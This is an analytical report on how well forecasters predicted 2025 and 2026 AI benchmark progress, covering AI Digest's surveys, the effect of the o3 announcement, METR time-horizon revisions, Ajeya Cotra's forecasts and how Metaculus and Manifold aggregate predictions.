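On 20 December 2024, three weeks after AI Digest opened its survey for 2025, OpenAI announced o3, a model with much higher reported scores in mathematics and coding than its predecessors. The survey stayed open for another month, much as LEAP's Wave 8 was still open when METR published its result for Mythos. According to AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Comparing the two groups gives a rough idea of how much the announcement changed expectations. The comparison also makes the survey's nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath look much less impressive.

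### The two groups on five benchmarks

Binksmith and colleagues chart the answers from before and after the o3 announcement separately for each question but don't state the medians in their text. They write that the later forecasts were generally more optimistic. Where that is true, the median of all the answers lies between the medians of the two groups. On Cybench, for example, the overall median was 62%, so the early group's median was at most 62% and the later group's was at least 62%.

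| Benchmark | Best score listed before o3 | Best score listed after o3 | Early median | Later median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | At most 1.1 | At least 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | At most 88% | At least 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | At most 62% | At least 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | At most 60% | At least 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | About 10% | About 50% | 40.7% |

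If the forecasters who responded after the announcement were more optimistic on every benchmark than those who responded before it, the early group was at least 20 points too low on Cybench and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, and the later group was at least seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. The announcement may have made forecasts worse there, since an early median of 80% would have been almost exactly right.

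The listed score changed substantially on only two of the five benchmarks. Nobody had published a Cybench result for o3 even by May 2025, so a respondent who raised her Cybench forecast because of o3 was guessing that a model good at mathematics and coding would also be good at hacking. Any difference between the groups on Cybench, OSWorld or RE-Bench therefore reflects such guesses or differences in who answered, not a new score on the benchmark.

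Some respondents who answered before o3 was announced overestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement, and writes in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project overestimated progress on RE-Bench.

The leaderboard, which covers all the survey's questions, suggests that answering later helped somewhat. Kokotajlo finished 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents, so only eight of the top 41 had answered before the o3 announcement, compared with about 14 expected if timing made no difference. But Cotra came third without knowing about o3, so answering early did not rule out a high rank.

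### The FrontierMath medians

The estimates of 10% and 50% in the table combine two descriptions of the same data. Epoch AI says the median was "around 30%" below the result before o3 and "around 10%" above it afterward, which could mean relative differences or percentage points. If the early median was 30% lower than 40.7% in relative terms, it was about 28.5%. But Binksmith and colleagues write that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early median, so the two accounts would conflict. If Epoch AI meant percentage points, the early median was about 11%, which fits both accounts.

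The later median is less certain. It was about 51% if Epoch AI's comparison is in percentage points, or about 45% if it is relative. Epoch AI gives both comparisons in one sentence, so it probably used the same unit for both, which makes 51% more likely.

The overall median gives another check. The early respondents made up about a third of the ranked forecasters. If they made up the same share on this question, and 90% of them forecast less than 40%, then about 30% of the later respondents must also have forecast less than 40% for the overall median to be 40%. This is quite plausible for a group with a median near 50%.

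Metaculus carried the same questions and offers a weak parallel. An undated copy of AI Digest's survey there shows a median forecast of 14% for FrontierMath from five forecasters. It probably dates from before the o3 announcement, since few people would expect the best score at the end of 2025 to be lower than one already reported. Another undated copy, of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), shows a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. Both groups are very small and the second copy could be from much later, but the increase is at least in the same direction.

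### How two misses produced an accurate median

The overall median of 40% was within a point of the result, but this was a coincidence. It fell between the early group's median, which was about 30 points too low, and the later group's, which was about ten points too high, so it doesn't show how surprised either group should have been. Someone who read only the overall figure would conclude that forecasters had expected the result, when the typical early respondent had predicted a score about a quarter as high.

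The survey's accuracy also depended on when people answered. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, the published median would have been about 10%, and the FrontierMath forecast would have looked like one of the largest underestimates in any of these surveys. If it had opened the survey on 21 December, the median would have been about 50%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. The median also depended on how many people answered before and after the announcement. In the example above, 90% of early respondents and 30% of later ones forecast less than 40%. If the two groups had been the same size, 60% of all forecasts would have been below 40%, and the overall median would have been lower.

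The respondents' 80% intervals don't resolve this, because Epoch AI reports them for everyone together. On FrontierMath, 101 of the 132 valid intervals (76.5%) contained the result. If a third of the intervals came from early respondents, 44 were early and 88 were later. Even if all 88 later intervals contained the result, 13 of the early ones must have too. So at least 13 of the 44 early respondents who gave an interval, or about 30%, would have allowed for a score of 40.7%, despite the group's low median. The true share could be anywhere from there to 100%, and finding it would require separate figures for the two groups.

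Before the final months of 2025, neither group looked particularly accurate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), published on 17 October, gives 29% as the best score it had seen in a single run. The early median was then about 19 points too low and the later one about 21 points too high. If the deadline had been in October, the announcement would have seemed to replace one error with another of about the same size. The record rose by nearly 12 points before the end of the year, and the later group ended up much closer.

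Epoch AI calls the later group's forecast a slight overreaction to o3, and its analyst says he made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he later wrote that even 75% had not seemed unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both would score close to 75%. He now thinks these levels do not predict well which problems a model can solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the right answer from an informal argument.

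The faulty problems that Epoch AI corrected in 2026 complicate this verdict. They capped scores at about 57%, so no model could have reached 75%, and a score of 40.7% corresponds to about 71% on sound problems. A later respondent who expected models to solve half of a sound test therefore underestimated them. But if she arrived at 50% by roughly doubling the 24% she saw, she still expected too much growth, because the faults lowered the starting score as well as the result.

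### How much of the shift o3 caused

The question asked for the best score by the end of 2025, which can't be lower than a score already achieved. An early respondent who had forecast 10% and then accepted that o3 had scored 24% would have had to raise her forecast by at least 14 points. So one would expect the announcement alone to produce a substantial part of the 40-point gap, even if nobody changed their view of how fast AI would improve in 2025.

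The other 26 points are harder to explain. Some respondents presumably took o3 as a sign that the next models would improve quickly. But the two groups were different people, and AI Digest did not ask the early respondents again. The news about o3 may have drawn in people who already expected fast progress. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 also tended to give higher forecasts on FrontierMath. If the later group contained more of them, its median would have been higher even if o3 had not changed anyone's forecast.

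AI Digest has some of the data needed to check this, since it asked respondents about their experience in AI and when they expected human-level machine intelligence. Comparing early and later respondents with similar experience is safer than comparing those who gave the same date, because o3 could easily have changed the date people expected but not their years in the field. Someone who said 2030 before o3 might have said 2028 afterwards, so matching respondents by date would remove some of the effect being measured. Second answers from even a few dozen of the 138 would be better evidence than any such comparison.

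Epoch AI reports that AI Digest also updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, which probably explains why some people's written reasoning on SWE-bench Verified started from 55%. If the update came some days after the o3 announcement, a few of the 275 later respondents may have answered after the announcement but still seen the old scores. How much they knew about o3 would have depended on whether they followed the news, so the difference between the groups would be smaller than the full effect of the information.

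### Disputed starting scores

The 24% listed for o3 on FrontierMath was an estimate. OpenAI had reported about 25% from its own tests. Binksmith and colleagues were unsure how much those runs had cost, so they calculated the 24% by interpolating between cost estimates for o3 and for human mathematicians, and marked it as unconfirmed.

Epoch AI settled the question with its own evaluations, which often give lower scores than the developers' figures. Its highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. Respondents started from a score based on OpenAI's tests but were forecasting one from Epoch AI's. Someone who multiplied 24% by 2.1 to get 50% would have forecast about 39% starting from 18.7%, and someone who added 26 points would have forecast about 45%. The later group's overestimate could therefore come largely or entirely from the starting score, though Epoch AI could only test o3 later, and the version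 or settings may have differed from those in OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's ties to FrontierMath were another reason to doubt its figure. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI had the problems and solutions at the time of the survey, except for a holdout set of 50. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained o3 on them, but a respondent who suspected it could reasonably have discounted the score. Two people who saw the same 24% may therefore have started from quite different beliefs about what o3 could do.

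#### SWE-bench Verified and repeated attempts

Epoch AI lists o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified as the starting point for later forecasters, although Binksmith and colleagues had excluded it as a best-of-five result. They allowed only one attempt because software engineers don't normally have the hidden tests that would show which of five attempts was correct.

A best-of-five score only loosely limits what a model would score with one attempt. A model with an independent 22% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would be expected to solve about 71% of them at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.78⁵). A model that always solved the same problems and failed the rest would score 71.7% with either one attempt or five. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, so the 71.7% score alone is not enough to determine how far o3 was ahead of the best eligible score of 62%.

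The choice also affects how fast progress seemed in early 2025. The best score rose from 62% in December to 70% by May under Binksmith and colleagues' rule, but it did not rise if the starting point is o3's 71.7%.

#### The missing Cybench score

US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported the 45% Cybench score for o1 that AI Digest overlooked. It was published on 18 December, two days before the o3 announcement. Respondents who answered before 18 December could not have seen the score there, so the omission mattered mostly for those who answered later.

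The technical report by the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) makes the omission look less clear-cut. The 45% is the share of tasks that o1 solved at least once in ten attempts. It averaged 34.5% on a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35% with ten attempts and 29.8% with one. The difference between 35% and 45% is four of the 40 tasks. The institutes also warn that the tested version of o1 had trouble using tools, so a better-adapted version might have scored higher.

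If AI Digest had applied its one-attempt rule from SWE-bench Verified to Cybench, o1's 34.5% would not have changed the listed score of 35%. But AI Digest had a good reason to treat the two tests differently. The institutes count repeated attempts on tasks where a user can easily check whether the model has succeeded. In a hacking competition, contestants search for a hidden string of text and can submit a string to learn whether it is right, whereas the software tests in SWE-bench Verified are hidden from the engineer. AI Digest also accepted repeated attempts on RE-Bench, where Claude's listed score came from the best of 128 half-hour runs on each task.

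On that reasoning, 45% was the right starting score, and the omission may help explain the low forecasts. If only single attempts counted, respondents started from about the right number but underestimated progress.

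## AI Digest's survey for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026. The AI Futures Project announced it on 17 January, and it closed on 25 January. People who learned of it from the announcement had at most nine days to answer, so they made their forecasts at nearly the same time, unlike the previous year's respondents, some of whom answered before o3 and some after. Respondents could again skip any question. The survey covered benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI helps its users).

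The announcement came out while the survey was still open, so it contains no group medians. AI Futures Project explains that the group forecast for 2025 was the median of the individual medians, and the organisers may do the same for 2026. The questions cover the period to 31 December 2026, so any comparison made before then is provisional.

### Why the questions changed

Several tests in the first survey were approaching their maximum scores, where a good model and a much better one score almost the same. The best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 82%, so it could rise by at most 18 points in 2026. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* estimates a theoretical maximum of 1.82. Some respondents had forecast higher scores than that, apparently without considering that there was a limit.

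For 2026, AI Digest included two measures with no fixed maximum. One is the doubling time of METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate instead of the 80% in LEAP's question. The other is the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks (37 when the survey opened). Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the older ones, so AI Digest could ask the same question every year.

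However, both numbers are estimates, which can change even if nobody tests a new model. In January 2026, for example, Cotra calculated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. The benchmark's faulty problems had made that score impossible to reach, and Epoch AI had to change how the index treated old FrontierMath results months after people had made their forecasts.

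### How the organisers will settle revised measures

Manifold hosts markets that copy the survey's questions and their rules. According to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the ECI question resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. If Epoch AI changes its method, rescales the scores or updates the benchmarks, the latest official scores still count. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person settling the question may convert them to the old scale or declare the question ambiguous.

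It may be hard to tell when a revision changes what a score means. Suppose Epoch AI re-estimates the index and every model gains three points, including Gemini 3 Pro, which led in January with 154. A year-end record of 171 would then equal 168 on the January scale. A forecast of 169 would be two points too low by the official score but one point too high on the January scale. Checking Gemini 3 Pro's year-end score would reveal the shift if all the models had moved by the same amount.

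A commenter under Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* quotes the survey's formula for the doubling time. A frontier model is one that set a record for its time horizon when it came out. For the latest such model, the organisers take all the frontier models from the preceding 12 months, plot the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. If the natural logarithm rises by b per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / b days. Using several models reduces the effect of a single lucky measurement, but the year's final record then doesn't determine the answer alone.

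If METR replaces its tasks with a "clear successor" that has comparable difficulty at the same task length, the organisers will use the new suite to determine the result. They may also include models released in 2026 but evaluated later. This is sensible because an evaluation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, and METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that had no time horizon.

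The same commenter calculated the result if METR published no measurements after the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Seven models would count, giving a doubling time of 3.7 months. The question could then be resolved, but nearly all of that 12-month window came before the survey closed, so a forecaster who correctly expected faster progress in 2026 could score worse than one who had only described progress in 2025.

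A third question, on a test of AI research ability called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, depends on whether one company publishes results. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* resolves as ambiguous if there are no 2026 results.

Eli Lifland again has the final say on all three. He has more discretion than he had on most of the 2025 questions because he may have to convert an index or decide whether two sets of tasks are equally difficult.

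### Changes to METR's measure during the year

| Date in 2026 | What METR did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 March | Corrected a mistake in its curve fitting | Recent horizons fell by up to 20% |
| 8 May | Added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview | METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable |
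| 20 November | Added much longer and more open-ended tasks | The range grew, but comparisons with earlier results became harder |

The first change came four days after the survey closed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

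The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Newer models now looked stronger and older ones weaker, so the trend line became steeper. An equal percentage increase for every model would only have moved the line up on a logarithmic scale, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Instead, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, or from about 3.6 months to 2.9, although METR had also re-estimated fewer models. Manifold's ranges are half a month wide, so the revision moved the figure down two ranges.

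The new suite also affected people's forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cite the new suite, new models and further analysis of the old data as reasons, so readers can't attribute the whole change to AI improving faster than they expected.

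Doubling times are still safer to forecast than particular horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis didn't vary the choice of tasks, so it doesn't rule out another shift like January's.

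Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The survey's 12-month window avoids most of this problem because the best models already had horizons of about an hour by early 2025, but an extrapolation from 2023 would not have avoided it.

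### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the end of 2026 on 14 January.

| Measure | Starting figure | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Highest ECI score | 154 | Not given | 169 | Not given |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
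| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Net favourability of AI | +4.4 points | −10 points | +4 points | +8 points |

Cotra forecasts revenue of $110 billion and calls this a roughly fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times the starting figure. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. If revenue is near $150 billion, it will be unclear whether she underestimated the companies' growth or made an arithmetic error.

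For METR's measure, she started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Reaching 24 hours from 4 hours 49 minutes takes 2.3 doublings, or about one every five months. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

By early March Cotra was working at METR and considered the forecast much too low. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, down from roughly 14.5 before the correction. In Planned Obsolescence, she says she didn't take the exact figure literally and gave more weight to what the model had done. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser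 and C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents were unlikely to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at that pace.

Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months means doubling every 3.3 months, slightly slower than the trend since 2024 on METR's new suite.

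### When the result is beyond the scale

METR can locate a model's 50% point well only if it has enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough longer ones that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 was already near the limit of what the suite could measure, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's 20th percentile, median and 80th percentile all lie inside that range. METR therefore couldn't tell whether a model released in February was still far below what she expected for December or had already exceeded most of her forecast range. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, acknowledges that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated.

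Longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that people can divide a month-long software project into parts much more easily than an hour of debugging. An AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might manage far larger projects by splitting them up, so the time one person needs would no longer be a good measure of difficulty.

In an informal poll posted under Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, METR staff gave an average probability of only about 60% that the question would avoid an ambiguous resolution. Assuming that METR would still report a comparable measure, 12 staff members gave an average 68% chance that the record time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours.

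Dropping ambiguous questions would favour people who expect slow progress. Suppose the true chance that the record passes 20 hours is 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 20%. If the organisers can settle the question either way, the expected Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.34, so the first forecaster does better. But if METR can measure only the lower outcomes, the question counts only when the answer is No. The penalties are then 0.25 and 0.04, and the forecaster who underestimated progress looks far more accurate. LEAP's question about the 80% horizon is less affected, because those horizons are several times shorter.

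### The position in November

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. It says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on work that requires judgment. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

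Lifland may have to decide whether the new suite is a clear successor to the old one. If 20-hour tasks requiring judgment are harder for AI than 20-hour coding tasks, using the new suite could make progress look slower than it was. Separate results for the automatically scored tasks would be closer to what people forecast in January.

Cotra's estimate of 24 hours was probably too low. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on the same day it added Mythos, which suggests that the record had reached that range by May. It is much less certain how far above 16 hours the record was.

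She essentially assumed that progress on the ECI would continue at its recent rate of 15.5 points a year, since her forecast of 169.5 is 154 plus 15.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Some of those models were unreleased, and the survey counts only scores that Epoch AI reports, so progress could be much faster inside Anthropic than the survey's result suggests.

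Cotra's other predictions offer a check that doesn't depend on either scale. In January she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, and several systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Planning events and making videos were roughly on track.

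These predictions also have problems. Cotra initially thought AI had passed her test of writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. She reclassified the result as ambiguous after others objected that AI could find the proofs but not explain them well enough. She had also chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. This was one reason she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments, such as nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, which she had given a 10% chance in January.

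## Benchmark questions on Metaculus, Manifold and other platforms

The questions from AI Digest's two surveys also ran on Metaculus and Manifold, where people could keep forecasting long after the surveys had closed. Anyone can join at any time and revise their forecast as often as they like, and each site shows the group's current forecast. Readers therefore have to choose which date's forecast to compare with the result, usually when they already know the result, and two reasonable dates can lead to opposite conclusions.

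### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus calls its group figure the Community Prediction. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median. On a benchmark question, each person enters a full probability distribution, and the site averages these with the same weights and displays the quartiles of the result.

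Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight so that its combined forecast responds when opinion shifts. But on a question with only 15 forecasters, the newest forecast counts almost 18 times as much as the oldest, and the four newest outweigh the other eleven, with 53% of the total weight.

Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster renews it. The group figure, called the Community Prediction, can therefore change even if nobody has changed their mind. In an example on the site, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, which gives a Community Prediction of 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%.

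### How a Manifold price forms

On Manifold, people buy shares in an answer with a play currency called mana. A share pays one mana if the answer is right and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 implies a 75% chance. Manifold first matches a bet with offers from other users, then fills the rest from an automated market maker, a pool of shares priced by a formula. Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the market maker for yes-or-no questions, which is adapted from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap.

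In the simplest case, the pool holds y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of Yes is n / (y + n), and every trade leaves the product y × n unchanged. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 of each and someone bets 100 mana on Yes. The pool gains 100 of each share, and the bettor takes out Yes shares until the product returns to 1,000,000. That leaves 1,100 No shares and 909 Yes shares, and raises the price from 50% to 55%. If the pool had held only 100 of each, the same bet would have raised the price to 80%.

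A Manifold price depends on how much each trader bets, so it is not an average of their beliefs, and in a small market one confident person can set it. For benchmark scores, Manifold usually divides the scale into ranges and sells shares in each. Readers can add up the prices, starting from the lowest range, to get a rough cumulative distribution.

### Which date to use for FrontierMath

The last forecast before a question closes can be misleading even about whether AI systems did better or worse than expected. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows quartiles of 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. Going by these figures, AI systems did slightly worse than expected. But the Hypermind crowd had forecast 21% for June 2023, when the record was that same 69.6%, so going by its forecast, they did much better than expected.

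The FrontierMath question for the end of 2025 opened on Metaculus on 4 December 2024, and Manifold ran the same question. The forecast changed direction more than once. The result was 40.7%.

| Date of the forecast | Platform | Central estimate | Participants | Position of the 40.7% result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably December 2024 | Metaculus | 14% | 5 | Above the median |
| Probably 12 February 2025 | Manifold, cash-prize version | About 56% | 14 | 17th percentile |
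| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | 65.7% | 15 | Below the 25th percentile |
| 25 March 2025 | Metaculus | 43.4% | Not shown | Slightly below the median |
| Late October 2025 | Manifold | Below 35% | 113 | 74th percentile |
| After closing | Metaculus | 42.4% | 22 | Slightly below the median |

Manifold's cash-prize version used sweepcash, a currency users could exchange for money. Manifold settled that version on 12 February by paying out on every range in proportion to its price. This makes sense only if nobody knew the answer yet, so the year was almost certainly 2025.

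The final Metaculus estimate of 42.4% was less than two points from the result, but this doesn't show that forecasters had expected it. On 11 December, Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, reported OpenAI's own score of 40.3% for its new model. By 21 December, the record was 40.7%, according to a page on Manifold. A record can't fall, so anyone who updated their forecast after that only had to guess whether another model would beat it before the end of the year. The final estimate would probably have been close even if the December score had surprised forecasters.

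It is also possible that hardly anyone updated their forecast. The estimate was 43.4% in March, only a point higher than the final estimate, so some of the final figure may come from people who chose a number in spring and kept renewing it. Those forecasts would have been accurate and made before the result was known. Only individual participants' dated forecasts could show how much of the final estimate came from people who already knew the score.

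The March estimate is better evidence of foresight than the final one because it came nine months before the result. But it was 22 points lower than the February estimate, and the reason is unclear. Expiring forecasts may have contributed to the drop. A forecast would lapse after about 39 days, a tenth of the 392 days the question was open. If Metaculus already applied this rule, forecasts made before mid-February would have expired by 25 March unless they were renewed.

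The two Manifold prices show how much the date of a forecast matters. A score of 40.7% would have disappointed traders in February 2025. By late October, Epoch AI had still seen no run above 29%, expectations had fallen, and the same score was slightly better than traders expected. The two groups of traders differed in size and in what they could win, so news doesn't fully explain the change. But both groups' forecasts could have been reasonable given what they knew at the time.

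The right forecast date depends on the claim. Someone who says that AI improved surprisingly fast during 2025 should use forecasts from the start of the year, but someone who says that GPT-5.2 was a surprise needs forecasts from 10 December, the day before its release. The October price is six weeks too old for the second claim.

Metaculus also ran a question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) shows an early median forecast of 64.6% for the end of 2025, with a lower quartile of 50.6%, from 14 forecasters. The list of related questions on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) shows that by October, 54 people had forecast and the median had fallen to 51.9%, with a lower quartile of 40.1%. The highest score Buntz listed in December was 41.0%, as reported by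 the developer. If the question resolved near that score, both medians were too high, and the result was well below the lower quartile of the early forecast but just above that of the October one.

That question also has a "spot scoring time" of 22 March 2025, four days after it opened. Metaculus can score the forecasts that stand at that time, which would give readers a freeze date that nobody chose with hindsight. But few people may have answered by then.

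### What a handful of forecasters can show

The Metaculus page with five forecasters showed a FrontierMath estimate of 14%, which had moved by 14.5 points within a week. It must have fallen from about 28.5%, since a rise would have started below zero. One or two people could easily have caused this change. The 14% is therefore weak evidence of what that small group thought, and weaker evidence of what people generally expected before o3.

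A few forecasters can give only a rough estimate of a larger group's median. If five forecasters are a random sample from a large group, each has a one-in-two chance of being above the group's median. The chance that all five are on the same side of it, so that even the full range of their answers misses it, is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. With 15 forecasters, a 96% interval runs from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, which could still be very wide. Metaculus' weights make the estimate somewhat less precise, because an average of 15 forecasts weighted this way is about as noisy as an equally weighted average of ten.

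Forecasters on these platforms choose which questions to answer, so they are not a random sample. Most could also see the current estimate before entering their own. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence the rest, but later reveals it.

Some benchmark questions attract many more people, such as Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, about scores before September 2026, which had 143 forecasters. Metaculus annulled the part on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so no forecasts on it count. The site annuls a question when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. A likely reason is that Epoch AI released corrected problems that June.

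Metaculus generally accepts a source's new figures if the source's method has changed only slightly. After a large change, it prefers figures from the old method or a similar source, and annuls the question if there are none. The rule protects forecasters from changes they couldn't have foreseen, but annulment removes the questions on which a benchmark's faults mattered most.

### When the answer ranges are too low

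The top range in Manifold's first FrontierMath market was too wide, running from 30% to 100%, presumably because such scores seemed remote when the best was 2%. By 18 January 2025, four weeks after the o3 announcement, that range had a price of 89% on the market's cash-prize version, which had 13 traders.

The traders put about 89% on the top range, which spanned 70 points, so a reader can't tell whether they expected a result of 31% or 90%. The lower ranges added up to about 11%, so a result of 40.7% could have been anywhere from the 11th percentile to the 100th. Placing it at the 24th requires assuming that the traders' beliefs were spread evenly over the top range, and there is no good reason to think they were.

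Manifold responded by opening a new market with ranges of 0–35%, 35–40% and so on, and said it would do the same wherever AI exceeded expectations. It had decided against starting with 20 narrow ranges because that would spread the market's liquidity too thinly. The market maker's formula supports this reasoning, since a modest bet can move the price a long way when the pool is small. Adding liquidity later may not help much. One user complained in a post on Manifold that in markets with several answers, much of the liquidity added after the market opens is lost.

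This was practical for traders, but it splits the record in two. The prices from before o3, when a score of 5% or 10% was still a serious possibility, are on the old market's page. Someone who finds only the new market might think traders had always expected scores above 30%. If Manifold opens new markets only after AI has beaten expectations, those markets also leave out the surprises that led to them, and averaging their forecast errors would make progress look more predictable than it was.

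Separate thresholds avoid this. In a Manifold market on METR's 50% time horizon, traders buy Yes and No shares in statements such as "more than 16 hours" and "more than 24 hours". On 1 February 2026, the Yes prices for those two were 71% and 34%. The prices for 20 and 21 hours were 53% and 45%, so the median forecast was between 20 and 21 hours. The market's creator can add a threshold of 100 hours without changing the price history of the others, and each threshold can settle as soon as a model passes it.

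#### Traders also forecast the ruling

The old FrontierMath market settled on its top range well before the end of 2025. A trader on the new market's Manifold page attributed this to OpenAI reporting 32% for its o3-mini model, which it had tested with its own software. Another trader objected that this figure was more than double Epoch AI's score for the same model. The record by Epoch AI's count was still 29% in October, within the 20–30% range. The December scores would have led to the same result as the early settlement, but until then the price of a range depended partly on whose measurements traders thought would count.

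A trader on the old market's Manifold page asked what the result would be if the question closed at the end of 2024, shortly after the o3 announcement. The answer was uncertain because the survey's rules capped an AI system's computing costs at what people would be paid to reach the same score, and OpenAI had shown scores of 8% and 25%, apparently for a cheap setting and an expensive one.

The organisers first guessed that o3 had cost $20 a problem at 8% and $10,000 at 25%, and that people would cost $200 and $1,000 respectively. On a logarithmic scale, the lines through each pair of points cross at about 16%. The organisers then revised their guesses for o3 to $7 and $1,200, which moved the crossing to about 24%. The trader had guessed a result between 5% and 10%. The same announcement could therefore have settled the market in any of three ranges, depending on costs that nobody outside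 OpenAI knew.

### The 2026 market on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Manifold market on the highest ECI score of 2026 has narrower ranges, so it gives a more useful distribution. On 25 March 2026, a mirror of Manifold's site showed prices of 1.8% for a score below 155, 4% for 155–160 and 11% for 160–165, a total of 16.8%. The price for 165–170 was 21%. A score of 167 is two-fifths of the way through that range, so if the probability is spread evenly within it, 167 is at about the 25th percentile (16.8 + 0.4 × 21).

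| Date | Traders | Median | Percentile of 167 | Limits without even spreading | Percentile of 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2026 | 24 | 172 | 25th | 17th to 38th | 61st |
| 19 April 2026 | 28 | 174 | 17th | 10th to 28th | 50th |

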